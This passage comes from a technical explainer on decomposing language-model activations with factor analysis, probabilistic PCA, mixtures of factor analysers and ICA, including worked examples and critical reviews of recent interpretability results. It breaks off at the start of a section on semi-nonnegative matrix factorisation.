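Since $\Psi$ is diagonal, covariance between different entries can come only from $W$, while the variance of a single entry can come from either $W$ or $\Psi$. *Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (Tipping and Bishop, 1999) calls this the fundamental difference from PCA, which treats variance and covariance identically.

Take four variables. The first three share one factor with loadings of 1 and each have noise of variance 0.5. The fourth is independent of the others and has variance 10:

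$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 10, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so PC1 is the fourth variable and PC2 is the shared factor. Factor analysis with one factor recovers $W = (1,1,1,0)^\top$ and $\Psi = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 10)$. The fourth variable's loading is zero because the noise term accounts for all of its variance.

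### Fitting the model

The average log-likelihood per row depends on the data only through the sample covariance $S$:

$$-\tfrac12\left[d\log 2\pi + \log|C| + \mathrm{tr}(C^{-1}S)\right].$$

No formula gives the best $W$ and $\Psi$ directly, so the usual approach is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, as described by Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*. After centring the rows and guessing $W$ and $\Psi$, the algorithm repeats these steps:

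1. Estimate each row's factors by their expected value given the row, $\hat z = \beta\tilde x$, where
$$\beta = (I + W^\top\Psi^{-1}W)^{-1}W^\top\Psi^{-1}.$$
Also compute $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top \mid x] = I - \beta W + \hat z\hat z^\top$, which accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate.
2. Regress the rows on their factors to get new loadings:
$$W_{\text{new}} = \Big(\sum_i \tilde x_i \hat z_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i \mathbb{E}[zz^\top \mid x_i]\Big)^{-1}.$$
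3. Set each entry of $\Psi$ to the variance that the new loadings leave unexplained in that entry.

In the four-variable example, $W^\top\Psi^{-1} = (2, 2, 2, 0)$ and $I + W^\top\Psi^{-1}W = 7$, so the estimated factor is $\tfrac{2}{7}(\tilde x_1 + \tilde x_2 + \tilde x_3)$, which does not depend on the fourth variable. For the row $(1,1,1,0)$ the estimate is 6/7 rather than 1, because the model attributes part of the row to noise.

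### Why a massive activation can survive

Factor analysis solves the problem of massive activations only when the extreme values are confined to one entry. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two entries, 1415 and 2533. If both are large at the same tokens and close to zero elsewhere, they are almost perfectly correlated, and $\Psi$ cannot represent this correlation because it is diagonal.

Suppose we replace the fourth variable with two variables, each with variance 10, whose covariance is 9.5. In a one-factor model, using the factor for the first three variables raises the average log-likelihood by 0.67 nats per row over a noise-only model, while using it for the new pair raises it by 1.16 nats. The better fit therefore uses the factor for the pair. This would still be true if the pair's variances were 0.01 instead of 10 and the correlation were unchanged. Factor analysis responds to correlation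 regardless of scale, which protects it from a large signal confined to one dimension but not from an outlier shared by several dimensions.

Factor analysis also depends on the choice of coordinates. Tipping and Bishop point out that it gives an equivalent result when individual entries are rescaled, but not when the data's axes are rotated. PCA gives an equivalent result after rotation but not after rescaling. Rotating the third and fourth variables of the original example by 45 degrees gives two entries with variance 5.75 and correlation 0.74. The large independent signal now looks shared, although the cloud of points has the same shape.

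Factor analysis assumes independent noise in each entry of the activation vector. The architecture does not justify this assumption for the residual stream, because it gives individual entries no special status. The coordinate system is not wholly arbitrary in trained models, since massive activations occur in particular entries, but the assumption still needs a separate justification.

### Probabilistic PCA

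If every entry has the same noise variance, $\Psi = \sigma^2 I$, the model becomes *probabilistic PCA*. Tipping and Bishop prove that its likelihood has an exact maximum at

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d-q}\sum_{j=q+1}^d \lambda_j, \qquad W = V_q(\Lambda_q - \sigma^2 I)^{1/2}R,$$

where $V_q$ holds the first $q$ eigenvectors of the sample covariance, $\Lambda_q$ holds their eigenvalues and $R$ is any rotation. The noise variance is the average of the discarded eigenvalues, and the loadings span the same subspace as the first $q$ principal components.

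With one factor, probabilistic PCA fits the four-variable example badly. The noise variance is $(3.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 1.5$, and the only nonzero loading is $\sqrt{8.5} \approx 2.9$ on the fourth variable. The fitted covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 10)$, which matches every variance but omits all the correlations. The log-likelihood is 0.67 nats per row lower than for factor analysis.

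Probabilistic PCA finds the same subspace as PCA, but its expected coordinates are shrunk towards zero. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the eigenvalues were 9 and 1, and PCA reconstructed the centred row $(3,1)$ as $(2,2)$. Probabilistic PCA treats one ninth of the variance along PC1 as noise, so the reconstruction from its expected factor is $(1.78, 1.78)$. Tipping and Bishop give a correction that restores the PCA reconstruction.

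A probability model also provides a way to choose the number of factors. Tipping and Bishop used a data set of 38 viruses with 18 measurements each and estimated prediction error as the negative log-likelihood per example. The error was lowest with two factors, at 14.8, compared with 16.8 for one and 15.6 for three. A full covariance matrix, with 171 free parameters, had an error of 3,193.5 because 38 examples were far too few to fit it. Ordinary PCA's reconstruction error on the training data can't be used to choose the number of components this way, because it can only fall as components are added.

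### The subspace is identified and the axes are not

Rotating the factors of a factor model leaves its likelihood unchanged, just as rotating PCA's components within their subspace leaves its reconstructions unchanged. For any rotation $Q$ of the factors, $(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WW^\top$, so the loadings $W$ and $WQ$ fit equally well, however much data there is. Suppose a two-factor model of four variables has loadings $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. You would probably say that one hidden variable drives the first pair and another drives the second. Rotating by 45 degrees gives $(1,1,1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,-1,1,1)/\sqrt2$, which looks like one general factor and one contrast between the pairs but fits the data equally well.

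Factor analysis can thus support a claim about the subspace spanned by $W$, but identifying a single loading requires an additional rule. PCA orders orthogonal axes by variance, and independent component analysis (ICA) chooses axes along which the data look least Gaussian. Tipping and Bishop also mention that neither factor of a two-factor model has to match the factor of a one-factor model, but in probabilistic PCA each additional factor can leave the earlier axes in place.

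### One model for each region

A single factor analysis covers the whole data set with one flat subspace. Ghahramani and Hinton combined many of them, giving each region $j$ a weight $\pi_j$, a centre $\mu_j$ and loadings $W_j$:

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^K \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j), \qquad C_j = W_jW_j^\top + \Psi.$$

To generate a row, the model samples a region according to the weights, then samples the row from that region's factor analyser. If the data lie on a rolled-up sheet of paper, each region could cover one nearly flat patch, so the mixture can follow the curved surface. But each patch's axes can rotate freely, so the patches share no coordinate system, and the mixture doesn't provide a single coordinate that runs along the whole surface.

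Bayes' rule gives the probability that a row came from region $j$, called the region's *responsibility* for the row:

$$r_j(x) = \frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}.$$

A region's responsibility for a point depends on the region's shape as well as the point's distance from its centre. Let region A have centre $(0,0)$ and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$, and region B have centre $(6,0)$ and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1,9)$, with equal weights. The point $(3.5, 0)$ is closer to B's centre, but A's responsibility for it is 0.92 because A is wide along the first axis and B is narrow.

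Within each region, the expected coordinates $\hat z_j$ follow from the same formula as before, with $x - \mu_j$ in place of the centred row. The reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \sum_j r_j(x)\,(\mu_j + W_j\hat z_j).$$

Small differences in fit add up over thousands of dimensions, so one region usually has nearly all the responsibility for an activation. The reconstruction is then that region's centre plus an offset within its subspace.

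Earlier methods first clustered the data, then ran PCA in each cluster. *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers* notes that assigning each point to a single cluster makes the overall objective non-differentiable. Responsibilities, the probabilities that a point belongs to each cluster, avoid this and let the shape of each subspace influence which points belong to it.

Low rank keeps the number of parameters manageable. With $d = 4{,}096$, 8,000 regions and ten factors per region, the loadings contain about 328 million numbers, compared with 67 billion for full covariance matrices.

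### Training mixtures on language models

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on residual stream vectors from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each layer they trained versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, using 100 million activations from The Pile, a large text collection.

Shafran and colleagues chose the initial centres by running K-means on a sample of 4 million activations. K-means repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. They initially gave all regions equal weight, drew the loadings at random and set $\Psi$ to the identity matrix. They then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to maximise the likelihood, without the EM steps Ghahramani and Hinton had used.

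The solution depends on where training starts. Training from K-means centres converged in 28,008 steps. Starting from random data points was slightly faster, at 26,136 steps, but reached a worse likelihood. Starting from entirely random centres took 38,880 steps and often gave poor solutions whose centres were all about equally far apart. Shafran and colleagues report no comparison of runs with different random seeds, so it isn't known how many regions would recur across seeds. This matters because most SAE features fail to recur in the same kind of test.

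All 12 mixtures used ten factors per region, which Shafran and colleagues describe as a practical compromise between capturing local variation and keeping training tractable. Ghahramani and Hinton had recommended choosing both the number of regions and the number of factors by likelihood on held-out data. In *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, Ghahramani and Beal later presented a method that infers both automatically and allows the number of factors to differ between regions. Because the 12 mixtures had a fixed number of factors, they cannot show whether activations have about ten local dimensions.

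### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label 600 regions, giving it 25 passages for each. *Narrow* regions centre on one word or a fixed pattern, such as "National" in various contexts. *Broad* regions cover a theme, such as film genres. Gemma's regions were mostly narrow, and more so in the larger mixtures, while Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000 regions. The labels agreed perfectly with those of three human annotators on the 29 regions checked.

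Moving an activation towards the centre of the film region made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Moving it along a single loading favoured fantasy and role-playing games, television series, or detective and spy stories, depending on the loading. In the "National" region, the loadings distinguished historic registers, sports leagues and government committees.

Shafran and colleagues also labelled loadings as semantic (related to meaning) or syntactic (related to form). Narrow regions had more syntactic loadings, and broad regions had more semantic ones. These labels are less secure, because human annotators agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Each region's axes can also rotate freely, so another run could find the same subspace with loadings that would get different labels.

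Neighbouring regions often share a theme. GPT-5-mini compared 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures with their three nearest neighbours, measured by the distance between centres. It found that 61% of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour, 36% with at least two and 20% with all three. Shafran and colleagues conclude that a concept such as emotion spans a group of regions. The strength of the pattern is hard to judge without the rate for randomly chosen regions, especially since the instructions let GPT-5-mini count related themes as shared.

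If concepts extend over groups of regions, searching for a concept in only one region will miss part of it. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts with several possible values, uses MFA in this way, selecting only the region most associated with each concept.

### Reconstruction and combinations of features

Shafran and colleagues measured reconstruction error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. The table gives mean squared error per entry, which is comparable only within a row.

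| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The K-means column gives the error from replacing each activation with its nearest centre. With 32,000 regions, this error is at least as high as that of an MFA with 1,000, so adding ten local dimensions to each region reduces error at least as much as using 32 times as many regions. The comparison shows that local subspaces improve on clustering, but because it omits PCA, it does not show how much they improve on a single global subspace.

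The paper says that SAEs had lower error in every setting, but its own numbers contradict this. The largest mixture did slightly better than the SAE at Gemma's layer 18, and all the mixtures did much better at Llama's layer 8. There, even K-means with 1,000 centres had a lower error (0.007) than the SAE. A few extreme rows may be the cause, since the Llama SAEs were trained without start tokens and an SAE can fail badly on long vectors that were absent from its training data. Measuring error separately for ordinary and extreme rows would test this explanation.

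A more basic limitation of mixtures is that they can need many regions when features combine. Suppose an activation is the sum of one of 100 topic vectors and one of 100 style vectors. An additive dictionary needs 200 directions to represent every combination, but a mixture with one region per combination needs 10,000 regions. Local factors can reduce that number if the combinations lie near a common low-dimensional subspace. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which proposes a rival method based on sums of small subspaces, makes this objection to MFA. In its tests on vision models, MFA's overall reconstruction score levelled off near 0.47.

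Averaging over regions does not remove the limitation. If two regions each have a responsibility of 0.5, each is equally likely under the model to have produced the row, and the reconstruction averages their predictions rather than adding them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* had raised a related concern that a small region may have one clear meaning that combines several features, which clustering does not separate.

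Shafran and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. The model assigns even an activation unlike anything in its training data to a region, and the error can then be large.

### Finding variables that the model uses

Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, to test whether the components matter to the model's computation. One task, based on RAVEL, is to change a city's continent, language or country while preserving its other attributes. The other uses multiple-choice questions, and the target variable is the position of the correct answer.

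The first three methods in the table find components without labels, and a learned mask then selects among them. DBM (desiderata-based masking) applies the mask to the raw entries of the activation. DAS (distributed alignment search), which is also supervised, trains new directions to produce the expected answers. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
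| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
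| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat PCA in seven of the eight settings, by 7 to 16 points on the city attributes. The exception was Llama's multiple-choice task, where PCA scored 74.3 and MFA scored 70.5. MFA's lead on Gemma's multiple-choice task is uncertain. Shafran and colleagues list PCA at 77.9 on that task and say they took the baseline scores from Mueller and colleagues, who report 81 for PCA at its best layer. With that figure, PCA would be slightly ahead of MFA.

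These scores come from small mixtures that Shafran and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own training data, separately for each layer, rather than from the large mixtures described above. They tried 25 or 50 regions with 10 or 20 factors for the cities, and 100 or 250 regions with 25 or 50 factors for multiple choice. They reported the best combination, which gave MFA some extra chances to score well. Comparison with SAEs is harder still, because the SAEs were general-purpose dictionaries trained on other text. PCA is a fairer comparison, since Mueller and colleagues also computed its components from the task data.

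Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA's poor multiple-choice results come from having only about 100 training examples. The same shortage should hurt MFA, because even with several altered versions of each question, each of 100 regions would have only a few rows, too few to estimate 25 local dimensions reliably.

One way to test whether the division into regions is responsible for MFA's advantage is to restrict the mask to the region centres. When Shafran and colleagues did this in Gemma, the city scores hardly changed (86, 64 and 59), but the multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39. They conclude that the city attributes depend mainly on which region an activation is in and the answer position depends on variation within regions.

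However, in an appendix, Shafran and colleagues also fitted a single global factor analysis with the same rank as the mixture. This model does not divide the activations into regions, yet it matched MFA on the city attributes, so the gain over PCA there does not come from the mixture. It could come from the noise model or from the restriction to 10 or 20 factors. A comparison with PCA restricted to the same number of components would help separate these explanations.

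On the multiple-choice task, the global factor analysis scored only 35.0 on Gemma and 34.8 on Llama, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence for local structure. But PCA is also global and scored over 74 on both models. The factor analysis may have had too few dimensions, since Shafran and colleagues say that this task needs a higher rank. The evidence does not yet show that either task requires separate regions.

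### Steering towards a centre

For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way to a region's centre:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_j, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

For SAEs and DiffMeans (the difference between two class means), they added a multiple of a direction instead. They tested 250 random centres or features at each layer, prompting the model with "I think that". GPT-4o-mini gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the concept and one for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best steering strength.

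On Gemma, MFA's median score was about twice that of SAEs. On Llama it was about a third higher overall, although MFA did worse at layer 8. Larger mixtures did not consistently score higher. MFA also beat DiffMeans in most settings, but two supervised alternatives, stating the concept in the prompt and ReFT-r1, did better than all the unsupervised methods. ReFT-r1 trains a steering direction for each concept on labelled examples.

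MFA's advantage came from its higher concept scores. Its fluency scores were usually somewhat lower. At Gemma's layer 18, for example, the 8,000-region mixture averaged 0.85, compared with 1.00 for SAEs.

The scores depend heavily on the intervention. In a preliminary test on 100 MFA centres and 100 SAE features at the same layer, MFA averaged 0.24 when Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards the centres (interpolation), but only 0.12 when they added the centres as directions. SAEs averaged 0.20 with addition and 0.18 with interpolation. Each method therefore did better with the intervention chosen for it, and SAEs scored higher than MFA when both used addition.

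Shafran and colleagues also scored each centre or feature against its own description, so the methods had different targets. A broad theme such as films may be easier to express in a short continuation than a specific SAE feature. The test used the centres but not the loadings, which makes K-means the natural baseline. Its centres might steer just as well, but the comparison did not include it.

### The interpretability comparison

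Shafran and colleagues also asked how much of each decomposition people can interpret. They wrote a reconstruction as a sum of vectors $v_i$ and computed the *interpretability fraction*,

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \|v_i\|}{\sum_i \|v_i\|},$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of vectors judged interpretable. On 50 activations per method, the average was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs.

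The two numbers come from different judging procedures. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if a language model judged its published description relevant to the token and its context. For MFA, the centre had a description based on its most typical passages, but the offset did not need one. Graduate students looked at the ten passages nearest to the activation and the ten farthest from it within the region's subspace. The offset counted as interpretable if the activation and the near passages shared a clear concept that was absent or much weaker in the far ones.

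The offset's test is easier to pass in one important respect, because the annotators could find a concept after seeing the neighbours, while an SAE feature had to match a description written in advance. Many sets of coordinates that keep similar passages together might pass the neighbour test, including PCA coordinates within a K-means cluster, but Shafran and colleagues did not run such a control. A fairer comparison would apply the neighbour test to SAE coefficients as well, or require a written description of the MFA offset before anyone sees the new activation.

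The formula also gives higher scores to decompositions with one long, easily described vector. If a centre has length 9 and the offset has length 1, an interpretable centre alone gives a score of 0.9. An SAE divides the same activation among dozens of features, each of which must be judged interpretable separately. The score also ignores reconstruction error, which at Gemma's layer 6 was larger for MFA than for the SAE. The gap between 0.96 and 0.29 is therefore weak evidence that MFA explains more of an activation, although a centre and an offset are fewer things to inspect than dozens of features.

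## Independent components and nonnegative factors

Factor analysis can identify a subspace but leaves the axes inside it free to rotate, and PCA fixes its axes only by ranking variance. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) fixes them by assuming that the hidden variables are statistically independent and not Gaussian. *Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation* (SNMF) assumes instead that the amount of each feature present is either zero or positive. Both methods are old, but for several years interpretability researchers mostly used SAEs instead. Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that researchers were wrong to pass over ICA, because earlier tests had run it badly.

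### Whitening leaves a rotation to find

ICA treats each centred row as a mixture of hidden sources,

$$\tilde x = Ds,$$

where the entries of $s$ are independent with variance 1. The columns of $D$ are the directions of the sources, and they need not be orthogonal. The covariance of the data is $C = DD^\top$, and many different matrices $D$ give the same $C$.

After centring, the next step is to whiten the data with $z = K\tilde x$, where $K = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top$ and $\Lambda$ and $V$ contain the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $C$. Since $z = KDs$ and both $z$ and $s$ have identity covariance, $KD$ must be a rotation, apart from possible sign flips. The next task is to find the rotation $W$ that recovers the sources, $s = Wz$. The covariance cannot determine $W$, because every rotation of whitened data has the same covariance.

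ICA uses the shape of the distribution instead. The simplest measure of shape is *excess kurtosis*,

$$\kappa(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-\bar y)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(y-\bar y)^2]\big)^2} - 3,$$

which is zero for a Gaussian variable and large for one that is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. Suppose a source is zero 99% of the time and $+10$ or $-10$ otherwise, with equal probability. Its variance is 1 and its excess kurtosis is 97.

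For independent sources with variance 1 and weights $a_i$ whose squares add up to 1,

$$\kappa\Big(\sum_i a_i s_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i^4\,\kappa(s_i).$$

An equal mixture of two such sources therefore has an excess kurtosis of 48.5, and an equal mixture of 100 has 0.97. Mixing makes distributions look more Gaussian, so the least Gaussian projections are the unmixed sources. For the same reason, projections of activations onto a random direction tend to look Gaussian even if the underlying variables do not.

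If the sources are Gaussian, every term in the sum is zero and all rotations score the same. No other statistic can distinguish the rotations either, because the density of whitened Gaussian data depends only on $\|z\|$, the distance from the origin, so rotating the data leaves its distribution unchanged. ICA can still recover one Gaussian source, because the other sources determine its direction, but it cannot identify the directions of two Gaussian sources within the plane they span.

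### FastICA

The fourth power in the kurtosis formula gives a single extreme row enormous weight. *FastICA*, the usual algorithm, therefore often replaces it with $\log\cosh y$, which grows only in proportion to $|y|$ for large values. A Gaussian variable with variance 1 has an average $\log\cosh$ of about 0.375, while the source in the example has an average of 0.093. FastICA looks for directions $w$ where the average is as far as possible from the Gaussian value. Starting from a random rotation, it repeats two steps:

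1. Update every row $w$ of $W$ with
$$w \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\big[z\tanh(w^\top z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[1-\tanh^2(w^\top z)\big]\,w.$$
2. Make the rows orthonormal again, with $W \leftarrow (WW^\top)^{-1/2}W$.

The iteration stops when the directions no longer change, except in sign. Liu and Han describe the goal as maximising the average $\log\cosh$. Maximising this average would favour light-tailed projections over the rarely active ones they want, but the update above can converge to either kind.

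### Reading a component and writing it back

ICA gives two vectors for every component, a row of the *reading map* $R = WK$ and a column of the *writing map* $D = R^\dagger$, the pseudoinverse of $R$. The reading map turns a centred activation into component scores, $s = R\tilde x$, so each row measures one component. The writing map turns scores back into an activation, so each column is the direction in which its component moves the activation.

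In the earlier example, "cat" had direction $(1,0)$ and "happy" had $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the strengths of the two concepts are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA can recover both directions, although they are not orthogonal. The maps are

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the writing vector $(1,0)$ raises the "cat" score by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Adding the reading vector $(1,-0.75)$ by mistake raises "cat" by 1.56 and lowers "happy" by 0.94. In PCA, the reading and writing vectors are the same because the components are orthonormal.

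ICA can return at most $d$ components from $d$-dimensional activations, so it cannot recover every feature if a model stores more features than dimensions.

### Getting ICA to converge on activations

Cunningham and colleagues included ICA as a baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and SAEs did better. According to Liu and Han, that baseline used an ordinary CPU implementation of FastICA without adapting it to language-model activations. For their own tests, they collected one million residual stream vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, at randomly chosen positions in documents of up to 1,024 tokens. On GPT-2's raw activations, standard FastICA converged in only 2 of the 12 layers.

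Liu and Han added a step, dividing each row by its length before centring, so that massive activations could not dominate the whitening. FastICA normally accepts a fit only when every component has settled, so one oscillating component out of 768 can cause a whole layer's fit to be rejected. Liu and Han also accepted a fit if 95% of the components had settled, and marked the rest as unstable.

| GPT-2 layers accepted, out of 12 | Raw activations | Normalised rows |
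|---|---|---|
| All components must settle | 2 | 8 |
| 95% is enough if the strict rule fails | 6 | 10 |

Together, the changes also cut the total number of iterations from 3,492 to 2,741. For layers that still failed, ICA was rerun with half as many components. With fewer than $d$ components, standard FastICA keeps only the directions with the most variance before searching for a rotation, so in those layers ICA discards the same directions that PCA would.

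Convergence is weak evidence that the components are real. With only 1,000 rows, 9 of the 12 GPT-2 layers converged, nearly as many as with a million, even though 1,000 rows are far too few for 768 dimensions. A typical row of whitened data has length $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, so a direction pointing straight at one of the $n$ rows has an excess kurtosis of about $m^2/n$ even in pure Gaussian noise. This is about 590 for $m = 768$ and $n = 1{,}000$. With a million independent rows, it is 0.6 for GPT-2 and about 4 for the Qwen model, which has 2,048 dimensions.

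Those figures give a rough threshold for ICA's scores. Liu and Han compared the kurtosis of ICA components with that of 32,768 random directions per layer, which were close to Gaussian. Because ICA searches for unusual directions, its components would have slightly higher kurtosis than random directions even on noise. A fairer null model would be ICA fitted to Gaussian data with the same covariance. Most of the components Liu and Han list individually would easily exceed that baseline, with excess kurtosis of 10 or more and sometimes above 200. SAE directions also had higher kurtosis than random ones, which is more informative because SAE training does not optimise kurtosis.

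A converged fit could also differ from one random start to another. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) report that ICA found the same underlying components from different starts, but they used only 32 components and applied ICA to whole-text vectors from embedding models. With large numbers of components, ICA gave no clear signal or failed to converge, which they attribute to small, uniform data sets. Their result is therefore weak evidence that fits with 768 or 2,048 components would be stable.

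### What the components respond to

Liu and Han drew 50 settled components at random from each model and labelled them by hand. For each, they looked at high-scoring passages, proposed a label, and wrote new prompts, some that should trigger the component and some that should not. One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 16.4 in a sentence about a tank and healers in a video game and −0.3 in a sentence of the same form about a manager and a team.

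One expert gave high-confidence labels to 127 of the 150 components and found no reliable label for 8. A second, unnamed expert then tested the 127 labels with new pairs of prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The second expert had seen each label before writing the prompts, which makes agreement easier than if the two had labelled the components independently.

Components with low excess kurtosis rarely have good labels. Liu and Han list the excess kurtosis of each sampled component, and in ten cases it is 1.2 or less. Only one of these ten has a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. The theory predicts this, because nearly Gaussian directions can rotate into one another without changing the fit.

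A drawback of high kurtosis is that components with more of it tend to need less context. Liu and Han measured this by cutting the text before a high-scoring token down to its last word, last two words and so on. They recorded the shortest stretch, up to 11 tokens, at which the component was again among the 15 strongest with the same sign. The rank correlation between kurtosis and the length of this stretch was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. For example, a component for the word "after" in GPT-2's first layer had an excess kurtosis of 298 and needed only that word, while a Gemma component for repeated identifiers with rising numbers had an excess kurtosis of 35 and needed about nine tokens.

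So an analyst who ranks components by kurtosis will mostly see token detectors. In the random sample, 98 of the 150 labels referred to a word, a surface form or a short phrase. Such components are easy to label, and Heap and colleagues found that SAEs produce many easily labelled single-word features even from untrained networks. The audit did not include an untrained model or principal components, so the rate of 127 in 150 is evidence that people can label ICA components, but weaker evidence that training or ICA is what makes them easy to label.

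Some components track context. Liu and Han wrote a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In GPT-2's embedding layer, the component scores are identical for all four because the embeddings don't depend on context. In later layers, the first river "bank" scores on components for water, places and sitting. The second scores on finance components because the text before it is "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults, then a", and the words that reveal the river come afterwards.

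### ICA against PCA and SAEs

When ICA keeps all $d$ components, ICA scores and PCA scores are both invertible linear functions of an activation (apart from its length). Comparing sparse probes on the two sets of scores therefore measures only how well each set of axes lines up with a concept.

Liu and Han ran SAEBench's sparse probing test on eight data sets, with two layers from each model. ICA and PCA scores can be negative, unlike SAE coefficients, so they split each score into a positive and a negative part and let the probe select either. ICA consistently beat PCA in all three models. It also beat ITDA, a method that builds a sparse dictionary with little training, and performed about as well as large public SAEs. For Gemma's layer 12, they also tried SAEs that use only a small part of their dictionary, and these did worse than ICA. Liu and Han plot these results as curves without exact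 scores, so the size of the gap between ICA and PCA is uncertain.

This is some of the clearest evidence that PCA's axes are poor candidates for concepts even when its subspace is good. The evidence applies to reading a labelled concept from a few numbers, not to reconstruction. Full sets of principal components and ICA components reconstruct equally well, and a smaller set of principal components has the lowest possible error for its size.

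The second test was targeted probe perturbation, in which removing the components for one class should harm that class's probe and spare the others. When Liu and Han removed a small or moderate number of components, ICA did better than public SAEs, but the SAEs caught up when many were removed. Part of ICA's early advantage may come from its smaller basis. Twenty components are 2.6% of a 768-component basis but a much smaller share of an SAE dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, so removing twenty is a bigger intervention with ICA. Liu and Han did not include PCA in this test. They acknowledge Chanin's audit, in which he advised against using the test.

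To see whether ICA and SAEs find the same directions, Liu and Han matched each ICA writing direction with the most similar SAE direction from the same layer. Among the 50 sampled components per model, the median absolute cosine similarity was 0.44 for GPT-2, 0.43 for Gemma and 0.42 for Qwen. The lowest values were near 0.1, and the highest were 0.68 to 0.75. If a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions were matched against 16,384 other random directions, the best match would have a similarity of about 0.08. A similarity of 0.43 is well above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees, so the typical ICA component is not a copy of any one SAE feature. Several SAE features together might still reproduce it, but this comparison covers only single features.

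Even where ICA produces a readable component, a simpler measure may be enough. Myntti and colleagues used 32 components to predict how well 25 embedding models would do on benchmarks. For translation pairs, they measured how concentrated the difference between the two sentences was in a single component. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with benchmark scores across ten language pairs. The number of nearest neighbours the two sentences shared, which requires no decomposition, had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.97. On questions and answers in 13 languages, correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.95 for neighbour counts and from −0.16 to 0.76 for the ICA measure. ICA did better on one task, recognising contradictions, where neighbour counts had almost no predictive value.

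### Coefficients that cannot be negative

SNMF places the data in a matrix $H$ with one activation per column and approximates it as

$$H \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, whose entries may be positive or negative. Each column of $Y$ gives the amount of each feature in one activation. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied this factorization to the vectors inside MLPs, after the nonlinear function. The individual entries of these vectors, called *neurons*, matter, so it makes sense to describe a feature as a group of neurons. Multiplying a feature by the MLP's output weights gives its direction in the residual stream.

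Take three neurons and two features, $z_1 = (2, 1, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, -1, 1)$. Three tokens contain the features in amounts $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$:

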